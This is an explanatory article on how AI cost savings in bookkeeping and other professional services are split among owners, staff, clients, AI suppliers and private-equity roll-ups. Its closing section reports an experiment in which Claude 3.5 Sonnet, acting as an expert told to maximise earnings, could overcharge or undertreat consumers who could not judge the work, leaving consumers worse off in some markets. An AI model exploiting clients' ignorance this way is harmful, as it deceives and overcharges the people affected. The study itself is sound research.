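# AI in small businesses and professional services: who gains when customer demand is concentrated

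## How an AI cost saving is divided

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools that draft text, read documents and sort financial records lower the cost of ordinary office work such as bookkeeping, marketing and research. Small businesses have their own staff do this work or hire outsiders, and accountants, lawyers and consultants sell it. When the work gets cheaper, the saving can go to the firm that uses the tool, its workers, its customers, or the company that supplies the AI. Who keeps it depends partly on who the customers are. Some firms depend on a few large clients. Others sell to consumers, and a large part of consumer spending comes from wealthy households.

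### Small businesses and professional firms

Countries define small business differently. The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) gives the usual American research definition, an independent business with fewer than 500 employees. By that definition, the United States has 36.2 million small businesses and about 21,000 large ones. Of the small businesses, 82.3% are nonemployer firms, whose owners work alone with no paid staff. The other 6.4 million have 45.9% of private-sector employees and pay 38.7% of private-sector wages.

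The office also puts small firms' share of gross domestic product (GDP) at 43.5%. This widely cited figure is for 2014, according to USAFacts' *What role do small businesses play in the economy?*, and is down from 48.0% in 1998. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, usually sets the limit for small and medium-sized firms at 250 employees. These firms make up over 99% of companies and 60% of business employment in its member countries.

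Professional services are expert work that a firm sells to clients. The Census Bureau's *Sector 54--Professional, Scientific, and Technical Services* sets out the official American category, which includes law, accounting, bookkeeping, payroll and consulting, but also computer services, advertising, photography and vets. The bureau says these trades "sell expertise" and depend almost wholly on their workers' skills, with equipment and materials mattering little. Labor is therefore such a firm's largest cost, and a tool that saves working hours can reduce it directly.

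Professional services produced $2.52 trillion, about 8% of the $31.1 trillion US economy, in the third quarter of 2025, at annual rates (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 the figure had reached $2.59 trillion, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product* (2026). The sector also has more small businesses than any other. The *2025 Small Business Profile* (SBA Office of Advocacy, 2025) counts 4.9 million, of which 4.0 million have no employees. The small businesses with staff employ 55.4% of the sector's employees but pay 47.7% of its wages. They pay roughly $91,000 per employee, compared with $123,000 at large firms.

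### How far small firms trail large ones

Small firms produce less per worker than large ones, and people who hope AI will help small firms usually point to this gap. *A microscope on small businesses* (Madgavkar, Piccitto and colleagues, 2024) compared small and large firms in 16 countries, using data from 2016 to 2019. It measured value added per worker, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, divided by its headcount. Small firms' value added per worker was 47% of large firms' in the United States and 84% in Britain. The average for ten advanced economies was 60%, and in professional services it was 61%. The gap exists partly because large firms have better technology and attract skilled people more easily, and partly because they keep the valuable work and hand the rest to smaller suppliers.

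In *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, starts from the 47% figure and argues for subsidies to speed up adoption. The gap looks different in newer figures from the OECD's *Labour productivity patterns across firm sizes*. In 2024, firms with fewer than 250 staff had on average 65% of the productivity of larger ones, down from 70.5% in 2013. In business services, a broad group that runs from shops and hotels to law firms, they had 87%, down from 98%. That 87% is not comparable with the earlier 61%, so it does not show that small firms have caught up. The OECD used turnover per person, which does not subtract what a firm buys in, so a business that resells expensive goods looks productive even if it adds little to them.

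A firm's size is also a poor guide to its productivity. The OECD attributes about 95% of the variation in productivity within an industry to differences between firms of similar size. The most productive tenth of firms in an industry produce around seven times as much per worker as the least productive tenth. A tool that raised every small firm's output by the same percentage would leave nearly all of that spread unchanged.

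### What gets cheaper and what gets added

A productivity gain means more or better output from the same labour and other inputs, or the same output from less. In an office, the most obvious source is saved working hours, including those spent on forms. The SBA Office of Advocacy estimates that federal paperwork cost small businesses over $81 billion in 2025, with more than 80% of the burden coming from the tax authority. Small businesses bring in $265 of revenue for each dollar they spend on this paperwork, while large businesses bring in $572. Small businesses therefore spend about twice as large a share of their revenue on it, probably because many forms take about as long for a small firm as for a big one.

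AI can also replace services that a business used to buy, or provide ones it never had. For *Generative AI and the SME workforce*, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries in late 2024. It asked about help with work that employees already do and about tasks that they can't do. A café owner who has a chatbot write a lease enquiry may be saving a solicitor's fee, or she may be getting help she would otherwise have gone without, in which case no solicitor loses income.

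A new firm needs a website, contract templates and some idea of its market before it has any customers. These start-up costs are fixed, meaning they stay the same however many customers the firm serves. If AI lowers them, the marginal cost, which is the cost of serving one more customer, stays the same, but more competitors can enter the market and may push prices down later.

The firm also has new expenses to set against the saving. It pays for subscriptions, usually per user, and someone has to spend time learning the tools and checking their output. The professional also remains liable for errors. If software puts a payment in the wrong tax year, the client will blame the bookkeeper, and the bookkeeper's insurer may too.

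### A bookkeeping practice

A hypothetical bookkeeping practice of five people has 100 clients, each paying $6,000 a year, so its revenue is $600,000. Labour costs $400,000 and everything else (rent, ordinary software, insurance) costs $100,000, which leaves $100,000 of profit. If AI cuts the labour cost by a fifth, the practice saves $80,000 a year, but it spends $1,800 of that on subscriptions and $10,000 on checking and training. Assuming liability costs don't change, the net saving is $68,200 a year, or $682 per client.

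A fifth is a generous assumption. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports an average time saving of 1.9% across 156 work tasks. Among the tasks with the largest savings, the closest match to bookkeeping is problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8%. Ten tasks, including handling customer complaints, take longer with AI. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes Microsoft's own field experiment, in which workers with its assistant finished some core tasks faster, with the biggest savings in writing documents. Significant increases in meeting time were as common among firms as significant decreases. Both studies looked at people using AI tools in their existing jobs. A practice that gave whole ledgers over to software might save a good deal more, but the $80,000 is meant to make the arithmetic clear and is not a forecast.

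It also has to turn into money. In a firm of five, a fifth of the labour cost is one average job. The wage bill falls only if somebody works fewer paid hours, or if somebody leaves and the owner doesn't hire a replacement. Otherwise the practice has a less hurried staff and the same payroll as before. If the saving does turn into money, the $68,200 can go to any of these places, or to some mixture of them:

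- The owner keeps it. Profit rises to $168,200, and the profit margin goes from 17% of revenue to 28%.
- The staff get it as pay. Shared among five people it comes to $13,640 each; if the saving came from cutting one job, the four who remain could have $17,050 each.
- Clients pay less. The fee could fall to $5,318, a cut of about 11%, with profit back at $100,000.
- Clients get more for the same $6,000, such as monthly accounts in place of quarterly ones. The freed hours then go into the extra work, and neither the practice's books nor the client's invoice records any saving.
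- The AI supplier raises its price. At $1,800 a year it is charging $30 per person per month, about two cents for each dollar of labour that its product saves. The practice would still come out ahead at any subscription below $70,000.

For the millions of owners who work alone, profit and pay are the same money, and the contest is only with clients and suppliers.

### Hours or a fixed price

Who gets the saving first depends on how the firm charges. Many professionals bill by the hour, while others agree a fixed fee for the job.

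Suppose the practice had been earning its $6,000 per client by billing 60 hours at $100. AI removes a fifth of the hours, so the client's next bill is for 48 hours, or $4,800. The client saves $1,200, well over the $682 that the practice gained, because each $100 charge covered some rent and profit as well as wages, and the client no longer pays any of that for the hours removed.

| | Before AI | With AI, fixed fee of $6,000 | With AI, $100 an hour |
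|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $600,000 | $600,000 | $480,000 |
| Labour | $400,000 | $320,000 | $320,000 |
| Other costs | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| AI subscriptions, checking and training | $0 | $11,800 | $11,800 |
| Profit | $100,000 | $168,200 | $48,200 |

So the hourly practice is worse off for having adopted AI. If it kept its whole staff and sold the 1,200 freed hours to new clients at the old rate, revenue would return to $600,000 and labour costs to $400,000, but the AI would still cost $11,800, leaving a profit of $88,200. Raising the rate helps more. With the smaller staff, a rate of about $111 an hour restores the practice's old profit and gives clients the entire $68,200 saving. At $125, the client's bill returns to $6,000 and the practice keeps the whole saving, provided that clients accept a 25% rise in the hourly rate.

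Under a fixed fee, a client who agreed to $6,000 pays $6,000 and may never learn that the work now takes less time. When the agreement ends, the client can collect other quotes, and if rival practices have the same tools, some of them will offer less.

### What moves the split

Three ideas from economics describe what happens at that renewal.

When the cost of producing one more unit falls, pass-through is the share of that saving that reaches customers as a lower price. If AI cuts the labour cost of doing one more client's books by $800 and the fee drops by $400, pass-through is 50%. It can exceed 100%, as it did for the hourly practice, whose clients saved $1,200 each. The calculation excludes the subscription and the training if they cost the same with 101 clients as with 100. Economists have formulas that predict pass-through from the shape of demand and the strength of competition.

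Price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. An owner can use it to judge whether a lower fee would pay for itself. If the practice cuts its fee to $5,318, each additional client brings in $2,118 after $3,200 of labour, assuming that no other cost rises. The practice would need about 32 more clients to earn as much as it would at the old fee. An 11% cut would therefore have to attract 32% more clients, which is an elasticity of nearly three. Each business needs roughly one set of accounts, whatever the price, so most of the new clients would have to come from other practices. An owner who doubts that they would switch has little reason to cut fees until a competitor does.

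Bargaining power is a party's ability to get a larger share of the gain from a deal, and it depends on what that party could do instead. A bookkeeper with an offer from another practice can ask for a raise. An AI supplier with several close rivals can't charge anywhere near $70,000. AI also changes the alternatives. A client that could never have kept its own books may now be able to do so with a $30 subscription, and can use that option to negotiate when the fee comes up for renewal.

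### Two kinds of concentrated demand

Client concentration is the share of a firm's revenue that comes from its largest clients. In the practice as described, the largest client accounts for 1%. Suppose instead that 40 of the 100 sets of books belong to one restaurant group, which pays $240,000 a year. The AI saving on those books is $27,280, enough to justify the group's effort in seeking competing bids. A single café would have to make the same effort for $682, and many wouldn't bother. Losing the café would cost the practice $2,800 a year, after deducting the labour it no longer needs. Losing the group would cost $112,000, two-thirds of the practice's profit with AI, even if the owner could shed the surplus staff at once. The two losses are equal per dollar of fees, but the practice can absorb the loss of a café while it looks for another client. The group could ask for the full $27,280,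 and then for more, and probably get it. Its threat to leave is weaker if moving 40 sets of records would disrupt its own business.

Spending concentration is the share of all consumer spending that comes from the highest-income households. Estimates of that share depend on the data and on who counts as rich. The related claim of a K-shaped economy is that spending by rich households is pulling away from everyone else's, like the arms of the letter. A restaurant can depend on wealthy customers as a group even if it has thousands of customers and none of them matters individually. Unlike the restaurant group in the example, wealthy diners don't negotiate. If they care little about the price of a meal, the restaurant can keep what it saves on bookkeeping or spend it on better food. Customers on tight budgets would notice a lower price more, but may have little extra to spend whatever the restaurant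 charges.

A business that depends on rich customers is exposed to the wealth effect, the tendency of households to spend more when their shares or homes rise in value and less when those values fall. If share prices fall and well-off diners cut back together, a restaurant could lose more in sales than it saved on office work, and its bookkeeper could in turn lose a client.

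## Two views on whether AI favours small or large firms

AI could save money for both a five-person bookkeeping practice and a rival with 5,000 staff, but economists, officials and people in the trade disagree about which gains more. Some argue that small firms do, because they can now cheaply get expertise they lack. Others argue that large firms do, because they can more easily afford the cost of making AI work well.

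### The case for small firms

A small firm goes without most specialists because it can't employ a fraction of one. A marketing manager on $70,000 a year would take nearly 12% of the practice's $600,000 revenue, but only about 0.1% of the revenue of a firm a hundred times as large. The practice could pay a freelancer for a few hours, but somebody would have to find the freelancer and explain the work. A $30-a-month chatbot can draft an advert straight away, though perhaps not as well. Economists use the term minimum efficient scale for the smallest size at which a firm can produce about as cheaply as bigger rivals. If software does work that used to require a whole employee, that size falls, and a firm of five can compete for jobs that once needed a firm of fifteen.

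*The Future of Services* (2025), by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, applies this to legal advice. General Catalyst puts annual legal spending at $30 million to $80 million for companies with $5 billion to $10 billion of revenue, and at an average of $13,300 for America's roughly 35 million small businesses. It expects cheaper legal analysis to bring small businesses "services they never knew they could access". The $13,300 average looks too high, because it implies a total of $466 billion, nearly half of General Catalyst's figure for the entire legal industry, and most of these businesses have no staff. Still, the argument depends only on small firms buying less advice than they could use.

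The SBA Office of Advocacy represents small business within the US government. In a 2025 press release, *New Advocacy Article Highlights Small Businesses Closing the AI Adoption Gap*, it estimated that firms with fewer than 250 employees were about a year behind larger ones in adopting AI. Its chief counsel, Casey Mulligan, said that small firms were already ahead in some uses, such as automated marketing, and that they tend to see AI as a way of "expanding their businesses and putting more people on the payroll". The economist Dinlersoz points out in *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* that AI use rose with firm size in 2017 and 2018, but he thinks generative AI may be changing that pattern.

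Park, a former innovation executive at the accounting firm EY, makes the boldest case for small firms in *Scarcity to Abundance*. Large professional firms have traditionally won through their brands, training and global offices, and Park writes that "AI inverts those advantages". A small firm has fewer old systems to replace and fewer partners to persuade, and it can use the time AI saves. If AI lets each consultant do the work of two, a growing firm takes on more clients, while a mature one has to cut staff or pay people who have too little to do. Park concludes that AI will make it easier to grow "from 5 to 50 than from 50 to 100".

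Park's argument depends much more on growth than on size. A bookkeeping practice with 100 steady clients has the same problem with surplus hours that he attributes to large firms. His example of a small firm also has a hundred people and a well-integrated AI platform. He concedes that large firms keep an advantage in regulated work such as audit, where clients are partly paying for a firm wealthy enough to bear liability. The consultancy Berkeley Research Group published the paper, which reads in places like a pitch to investors in mid-sized firms.

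### Coase and the size of firms

Both camps can find support in the work of the British economist Ronald Coase. In 1937 he asked why firms exist when an owner could buy each task separately on the open market. He answered that using the market has its own costs, now called transaction costs. The owner has to find a supplier, agree a price, write a contract and check the work. Managing people inside a firm also has costs, which is one reason a single giant firm doesn't do everything.

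Suppose an outside accounting practice would keep a restaurant's books for $6,000 a year, and dealing with it would take $1,500 of the owner's time. A part-time employee would cost $6,200 in wages and $1,000 in supervision. The employee is cheaper, at $7,200 against $7,500. If AI halves the cost of dealing with outsiders, the practice becomes cheaper, at $6,750, and the restaurant shrinks by one part-time job. But if AI also halves the cost of supervision, the employee costs $6,700 and the restaurant keeps the job in-house.

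Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, concentrate on the costs of using outside suppliers. They expect AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks for somebody, to compare prices, negotiate and monitor suppliers for very little money. An agent can collect dozens of quotes at once. They expect that once agents do this well, firms will significantly change what they make themselves and what they buy.

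*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) focuses on costs inside the firm. People can share only so much information in a day, and managers have to make sure that they are working. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and their designers can in principle remove any motive to shirk. A large firm can also copy an improvement from one agent to all the others. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling coordination costs suddenly turn an economy of many specialised firms into one of a few large firms that operate across many industries. They caution that a large firm does not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not necessarily harm consumers.

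Some costs of using outside suppliers may not fall much. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that the efficient firm may shrink, but unevenly, because moving out of a complex records system remains expensive. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) raises the question of responsibility. If an agent split a tax return among three cheap suppliers, it might be unclear who has to defend the return to the tax authority. Agents could also affect companies that sell packaged AI for accounting or law. According to *Going Headless?* (2026), customers will pay less for a bundle because agents make it easier for them to assemble the parts themselves.

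Coase's theory therefore can't be used to predict whether AI will shrink firms without measuring both kinds of cost. Even if firms do shrink, small firms may not benefit. A restaurant that stops keeping its own books, for example, could hire a local accounting practice or one with 5,000 staff.

### The case for large firms

Suppose a firm spends a one-time $200,000 to clean up its data, connect AI to its client records and redesign the work around it. At the bookkeeping practice's costs, saving 20% of labour yields a net gain of $13,640 per worker a year. If AI saves only 5%, the net gain is $1,640, because subscriptions, checking and training cost the same either way.

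| | 5 staff | 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Project cost per worker | $40,000 | $40 |
| Time to recover the cost if AI saves 20% of labour | 2.9 years | about 1 day |
| Time to recover the cost if AI saves 5% of labour | 24 years | 9 days |

The large firm can go ahead on either estimate, but the small firm's decision depends on a number it can't know in advance. In reality, a firm of 5,000 would pay more than $200,000 because it has more systems to connect, but its project would have to cost $200 million to match the small firm's cost per worker.

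*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of this argument, noting that a trained AI system, like other software and data, costs almost nothing to use again. A factory that trains a camera system to spot defects pays roughly the same for the training whether it then inspects a thousand parts or a million.

The heads of accounting firms far larger than the practice also worry about the cost of modernizing. In Bloomberg Government's *Private Equity-Fueled Shakeup Coming for Accounting Industry*, Steven Strammello of Crowe, which has $1.3 billion in fees, discussed the pressure on firms that haven't taken outside money: "You have to transform because if you don't, you're going to be irrelevant." Michelle Thompson of Cherry Bekaert, which has taken private equity money, said that "to modernize requires investment".

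A small firm can avoid commissioning a $200,000 project by buying a finished product, whose seller spreads the development cost over all its customers. The scale argument then applies only to work that must be done separately for each firm, such as sorting out its files and habits. This may take an afternoon for a practice that wants help with emails. It could cost a lot if the practice wants software to prepare whole tax returns from boxes of client papers, and the owner may still have to bear much of that cost even if the supplier serves thousands of practices.

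### Losing before gaining

Firms can also lose output while they adjust to a new technology, because staff spend time learning and fixing mistakes, and old routines stop working. The benefits arrive only when the firm has reorganised. Economists call this pattern, in which performance falls at first and later rises above where it started, a productivity J-curve.

McElheran and colleagues looked for this curve in American manufacturing, using Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation rise in their index of AI use was associated with productivity 1.33 percentage points lower. This comparison understates the harm because firms that expect AI to suit them adopt it first. When the researchers used reported shortages of AI skills to isolate the effect of AI itself, they estimated a drop of around 60 percentage points. That estimate applies only to plants whose use of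 AI depended on whether they could find the skills. But firms that already used AI in 2017 and survived to 2021 grew faster in revenue, output per worker and employment over that period.

That proviso matters more to a firm with little cash. Suppose the bookkeeping practice spent an extra $60,000 on temporary help while its staff learned the new system, and saved nothing in the meantime. After it also paid for subscriptions, checking and training, its first-year profit would fall from $100,000 to $28,200. It would then need a little over a year of the full $68,200 annual saving to recover the lost profit. A large firm can borrow or use profits from another division to get through this period, but the owner of the practice may give up partway.

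However, older businesses had the worst losses in the study. They had often dropped useful management routines, such as tracking production targets, and this accounted for about a third of their lost productivity. McElheran and colleagues reason that if every firm suffers the same dip, established firms will reach the benefits of scale first and industries will become more concentrated, but that the reverse could happen if older firms suffer more. Their results on age somewhat favour newcomers, but they also found that AI at one plant raised productivity at the same company's other plants, which favours large groups.

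The surveys covered factories before generative AI was common, and plants in the 2021 sample had about 170 employees on average. The dip may well be shallower in office work, at least until firms rebuild their main work around AI, because cancelling a chatbot subscription is easier than undoing a new production line.

### Buying small firms and adding AI centrally

Investors can get around the small firm's fixed-cost problem through a roll-up, in which they buy many small firms, pay once for the technology and install it in all of them. Private equity funds, which use investors' money to buy companies and usually sell them later, had already moved into accounting. Vien's *Accounting Enters Its Private Equity Flip Era* (2026) puts their holdings at around 24 of the 100 largest American firms. Accountancy Europe's *Private equity investment in accountancy and audit sector in EU* (2026) counts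 385 transactions across Europe in 2025, up from 43 in 2022. Many of these deals may have little to do with AI, but some buyers say there is a connection. The chief executive of the American firm UHY says that money from the investor Summit Partners "supersized our investment into AI", according to Thomson Reuters' *How accounting firm UHY is building a Big Four rival* (2026). UHY has since made about 15 acquisitions and combinations.

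Buyers now consider very small practices too. O'Bannon (2026), in *Private Equity Group Raises $21.5M to Acquire Accounting Firms*, reports on a group interested in firms with annual billings of $700,000 to $5 million. The hypothetical practice bills slightly less than the $700,000 minimum.

Benaich and Mrkšić (2025) describe the plan behind an AI roll-up in *‘AI roll-up’ investors think services firms can trade more like software companies*. An investor buys a service firm for about one year's revenue, automates the work and hopes to sell at a software company's price. Service firms sell for about six times annual profit before interest, tax and similar items, and software companies for 20 times or more. In the practice's case, the investor pays $600,000, which is also six times its profit, and AI raises the profit to $168,200. The practice is now worth about $1 million at six times profit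 and $3.4 million at 20 times, so most of the hoped-for gain depends on persuading the next buyer to value it as a software company. The former owner keeps her $600,000 but gets none of the increase unless she kept some shares.

Benaich and Mrkšić think the next buyer won't be persuaded. Most service firms bill by the hour, so the saving goes to clients, and contracts of three years or less give the investor little time to recover the outlay. Concentrix, a call-centre company, has deployed AI for over 1,000 customers and still has a profit margin of around 10%. Benaich invests in AI start-ups, and Mrkšić runs PolyAI, which considered buying call centres in 2019 but chose to sell them software instead. Their evidence comes mostly from call centres, whose corporate clients control the systems and must approve any change, whereas an accountant with a hundred small clients has more freedom to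 make changes.

The best-documented AI roll-up in accounting is Crete Professionals Alliance, since renamed Current. *Thrive-backed accounting firm Crete to spend $500 million in AI roll-up* (Reuters, 2025) reports that its executives planned to spend more than $500 million on American accounting firms within two years. *Thrive Holdings raises $2bn at a $12bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the group had more than 50 firms and over 2,000 professionals, and that its owner, Thrive Holdings, had just raised more than $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. OpenAI, which supplies the AI, also took a stake in Thrive Holdings and agreed to place its own engineers inside the companies that Thrive buys (OpenAI, 2025).

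Those engineers and Thrive's own spent six months on a system called Tax AI, which drafts tax returns for an accountant to review. Getting it to handle rental property income acceptably took about six weeks on its own. No five-person practice could have paid for this. The system processed 7,000 returns in the 2026 tax season. Srinivasan, Shamdasani and colleagues (2026) report in *Building self-improving tax agents with Codex* that it cut preparation time by about a third and raised throughput by about 50%. These are probably the same result, since an accountant who spends a third less time on each return can finish 50% more of them. The reported accuracy of "up to 97%" is a maximum, and six weeks after launch one return in seven still had fewer than three-quarters of its fields right. As Dina points out, nobody has audited Thrive's performance figures or published a baseline for them. The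 figures also don't show whether the accounting firms became more profitable.

General Catalyst backs similar companies in other trades. The results below come from General Catalyst or the companies themselves, some through PYMNTS's *Buy the Firm, Then Rebuild It With AI*.

| Buyer | What it bought | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Eudia | Johnson Hana, a legal services firm | No figures |
| Titan | RFA, which runs IT for financial firms | Setting up a new user takes minutes, down from weeks |
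| Crescendo | PartnerHero, a customer-service firm | Gross margins of 60–65% or more as the AI is introduced |
| Dwelly | British letting agencies | One manager can oversee over 300 homes, up from about 100 |
| Long Lake | 18 service businesses by August 2025; agreed in 2026 to buy American Express Global Business Travel for $6.3 billion | Staff productivity up 25–30% in managing homeowners' associations |

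A roll-up does give small firms scale. Current's chief executive, Steve Stagner, calls it "arming the rebels" against the largest accounting firms, and his partner firms keep their names, local leadership and some of their equity. How much of the gain they keep depends on the size of that equity share, which Current hasn't disclosed. General Catalyst, which stands to gain from this model, writes that technology builders "capture even more value" when they own the service firm than when they sell it software.

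Clients of investor-owned firms have not paid lower fees so far, at least for audits of employee benefit plans. Abramova and Barrios (2025), in *Financializing the Professions*, studied more than 3,600 private equity deals in accounting between 1999 and 2024. After the investors arrived, the firms grew faster and charged more for these audits, although federal rules leave little room to vary the service. ProMarket's *How Private Equity Is Quietly Rewriting the Rules of Professions* (2026) puts the increases at 7–12% within a year and 20–30% within three to four years, relative to similar plans, and suggests that greater market power is the most likely reason. Most of these deals predate AI roll-ups, so the study measures the effect of ownership, not AI. But an owner with the power to raise fees would also be well placed to keep any savings from AI instead of passing them on to clients.

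### What each view predicts

| | If AI favours small firms | If AI favours large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Small firms catch up, including in demanding uses | Small firms buy subscriptions, while large firms connect AI to their own records |
| Performance | Small adopters' sales and output per worker grow faster | Large adopters gain more, after an early dip |
| Entry | More new firms, many with few or no employees | New firms need more capital, and fewer of them last |
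| Market share | Moves towards small independent firms | Moves towards large firms and investor-owned groups |

A rise in the number of small firms using AI is consistent with both views, because a $30 subscription counts as adoption just as a $200,000 project does. A wave of new firms would be better evidence for the small-firm view, but thousands of people could start businesses and still take very little work from established ones. Market share is a stricter test, but roll-ups complicate it. If Current controls the 50 firms it has bought into, they no longer count as independent small businesses, so small firms lose market share even though each client still visits the same office and none has left for a better product.

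The J-curve also implies that young firms should gain sooner than old firms of the same size. Small firms tend to be younger, so a study that compares firms only by size could mistake an effect of age for an effect of size.

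## The view that customers and AI suppliers take most of the gain

Whether AI favours small or large firms matters less if neither can keep the saving. The bookkeeping practice buys its $30 subscriptions from a company that will sell the same product to every other practice in town. Once they all have it, none has a cost advantage, and some will cut their fees to win clients. On this view, clients get the saving, minus whatever the AI supplier charges.

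Nicholas Carr made this argument about computers in *IT Doesn't Matter* (2003). A firm gains an advantage from having something its rivals lack, and by then any firm could buy the same hardware and software. Carr expected computing to become an ordinary cost of doing business, like electricity. The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane had described a similar process, which he called a treadmill, in *Farm Prices* (1958). The first farmers to adopt a better machine earned more, because their costs fell while crop prices had not yet fallen. As their neighbours followed, output rose and prices fell, and the remaining farmers had to adopt the machine to stay in business.

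The practice could end up on the same treadmill. It keeps the $68,200 saving only until its rivals adopt AI too and the fee falls to $5,318. A practice that refused to adopt would then earn $531,800 in fees and spend $500,000, so its profit would fall from $100,000 to $31,800. The owner therefore has a strong reason to buy AI even if she expects no long-run gain from it.

This argument depends on rivals getting the same saving from the same tool. A practice with tidy records and staff who know how to check the software may save more than its rivals for years and can keep the extra saving. Even a two-year advantage is worth $136,400 to the practice.

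### How much of the saving reaches the fee

Under free entry, anyone who can do the work can open a practice. Economists count the owner's $100,000 as a cost here, on the assumption that she could earn about that much elsewhere. If practices earn more than this, newcomers open up and undercut them until the fee equals the average cost of serving a client:

- Before AI: ($400,000 labour + $100,000 other costs + $100,000 for the owner) ÷ 100 clients = $6,000
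- With AI: ($320,000 + $100,000 + $11,800 for AI + $100,000) ÷ 100 clients = $5,318

Labour cost per client falls by $800. Subscriptions, checking and training take up 15% of that, and the fee falls by the other 85%, the whole net saving of $682.

When demand is a straight line, a seller with no competitors passes on half of any fall in its labour cost per client. Suppose the fee is P = a − bQ, where Q is the number of clients, so the owner must lower everyone's fee slightly to win each extra client. If each client costs c in labour and fixed costs are F, profit is (a − bQ − c)Q − F. One more client adds a − 2bQ to revenue, and the owner takes on clients until this equals c. That gives Q = (a − c)/2b and a fee of (a + c)/2, so when c falls by $800, the fee falls by $400. The fee doesn't depend on F, so the price of the AI subscription, which is a fixed cost, has no effect on it.

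| With 100 clients in both cases | Free entry | Single seller, linear demand |
|---|---|---|
| New fee | $5,318 | $5,600 |
| Fall in the fee | $682 | $400 |
| Pass-through of the $800 labour saving | 85% | 50% |
| Clients' total saving | $68,200 | $40,000 |
| Owner's extra profit | $0 | $28,200 |

Holding the number of clients at 100 makes the two cases comparable, but a single seller would cut the fee only to attract more business. The practice's figures fit a = $8,000 and b = $20, so a $400 cut brings in 20 more clients. Profit is then $176,200, compared with $168,200 if the owner leaves the fee alone. She may not bother for an extra $8,000 if she doubts that 20 businesses would stop doing their own books.

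The 50% pass-through also depends on the demand curve being a straight line. Bulow and Pfleiderer (1983), in *A Note on the Effect of Cost Changes on Prices*, showed how much pass-through changes with the shape of demand. If a 1% fall in the fee always brings in 3% more clients, the most profitable fee is one and a half times the labour cost. This also gives a fee of $6,000 before AI, but the fee afterwards is $4,800, a cut of $1,200. To work out her pass-through, an owner needs to know not only her current fee and costs but also how clients would respond to fees she has never charged.

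### A client that brings 40% of revenue

In both cases above, clients can only accept or refuse the fee. The restaurant group that provides 40 of the practice's 100 sets of books can negotiate. Those 40 sets account for $32,000 of the labour saving.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to predict such deals in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). In his solution, two parties agree on the terms that maximise the product of their gains, each measured against what that party gets without a deal. Here the old fee of $240,000 stands if they can't agree. If the fee falls by x, the group gains x and the practice keeps $32,000 − x. The product x($32,000 − x) is largest when x is $16,000, so they split the saving equally. A later version allows for unequal bargaining power, and with three-quarters of the power the group would get $24,000.

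A competing offer can change the result. A rival with the same AI offers to do the group's books for $208,000, the old fee less the full $32,000. If moving the records would cost the group $2,000, it would gain $30,000 by leaving, so it won't accept a smaller fee cut from the practice. If moving would cost $20,000, it would gain only $12,000 by leaving, less than the $16,000 it can get by staying, so the rival's offer wouldn't help it get a larger cut.

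The practice also has to pay for the AI, and the group's share of subscriptions, checking and training is $4,720. After a $30,000 fee cut, the practice is $2,720 worse off than before it adopted AI. It would still accept the cut, because losing the group would cost it $112,000. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once the owner has paid for training, she can't get the money back, and the client has no need to compensate her for it. She would do better to agree a three-year fee before she invests.

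All the research on client concentration described here predates generative AI. Patatoukas (2012), in *Customer-Base Concentration*, used the reports of listed American companies, which must disclose customers that provide 10% or more of their revenue. Companies that depended on big customers earned higher returns, whereas they should have earned less if those customers simply took the gains. When a company's customer base became more concentrated, its operating expenses later fell relative to sales, and it generated more sales from its assets. One possible reason is that a large customer's work is more uniform. If a bookkeeper serves 40 restaurants with one owner, for example, the restaurants probably use the same software and send their receipts in the same format.

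Other researchers have disputed how general this result is. In *Customer-Base Concentration, Profitability, and the Relationship Life Cycle* (2016), Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan found that concentration was associated with lower profits in the early years of a relationship and higher profits later. Suppliers spend heavily on a new major customer before the relationship becomes profitable. In *The effect of major customer concentration on firm profitability* (2019), Hui, Liang and Yeung found a negative relationship overall, which fits the bargaining account better.

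Evidence from accounting also supports the bargaining explanation. Casterella, Francis and colleagues (2004) found in *Auditor Industry Specialization, Client Bargaining Power, and Audit Fees* that large audit firms charged a client less, other things equal, when it made up a larger part of their business in its industry. A supplier can charge large clients less and still earn higher returns if they are cheaper to serve. None of these studies shows what happens when a supplier's costs suddenly fall, and listed companies and large auditors have more alternatives than a five-person practice.

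### When clients cannot judge the work

Clients can demand a share of the saving only if they know about it. A café owner knows her tax return was filed, but she probably can't tell whether her bookkeeper missed a deduction or did more work than she needed. Economists call services like this credence goods, because the buyer has to trust the seller even after the purchase. Some clients are better informed. KPMG, itself an accounting firm, pressed its own auditor for a lower fee. But if most clients can't judge what the work requires, experts may keep the saving.

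In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested how language models behave in such a market. Four experts offered to treat four consumers, each of whom had an equal chance of having a big or a small problem. Only the expert could tell which. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the consumer. The expensive treatment cost the expert 6 points and solved either problem, while the cheap one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. After the experts set their prices, each consumer either chose an expert or opted out and received 1.6 points.

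Erlei ran the market under three conditions. With no rules, an expert could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under verifiability, consumers could see which treatment they got, so experts had to charge the matching price. Under liability, experts had to solve the problem but could still overcharge for a small one. The participants were Americans recruited online. The experts were people in some markets and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in others. Claude was instructed to earn as much as possible for the person it represented, and some versions also received data from 300 earlier rounds.

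| Points per group: four consumers / four experts | No rules | Verifiability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 7.4 / 3.2 | 8.6 / 3.2 | 10.1 / 5.2 |
| AI with instructions only | 3.6 / 5.2 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 7.6 / 12.4 |
| AI with data from AI markets | −0.8 / 10.0 | 5.1 / 4.3 | 13.7 / 6.1 |
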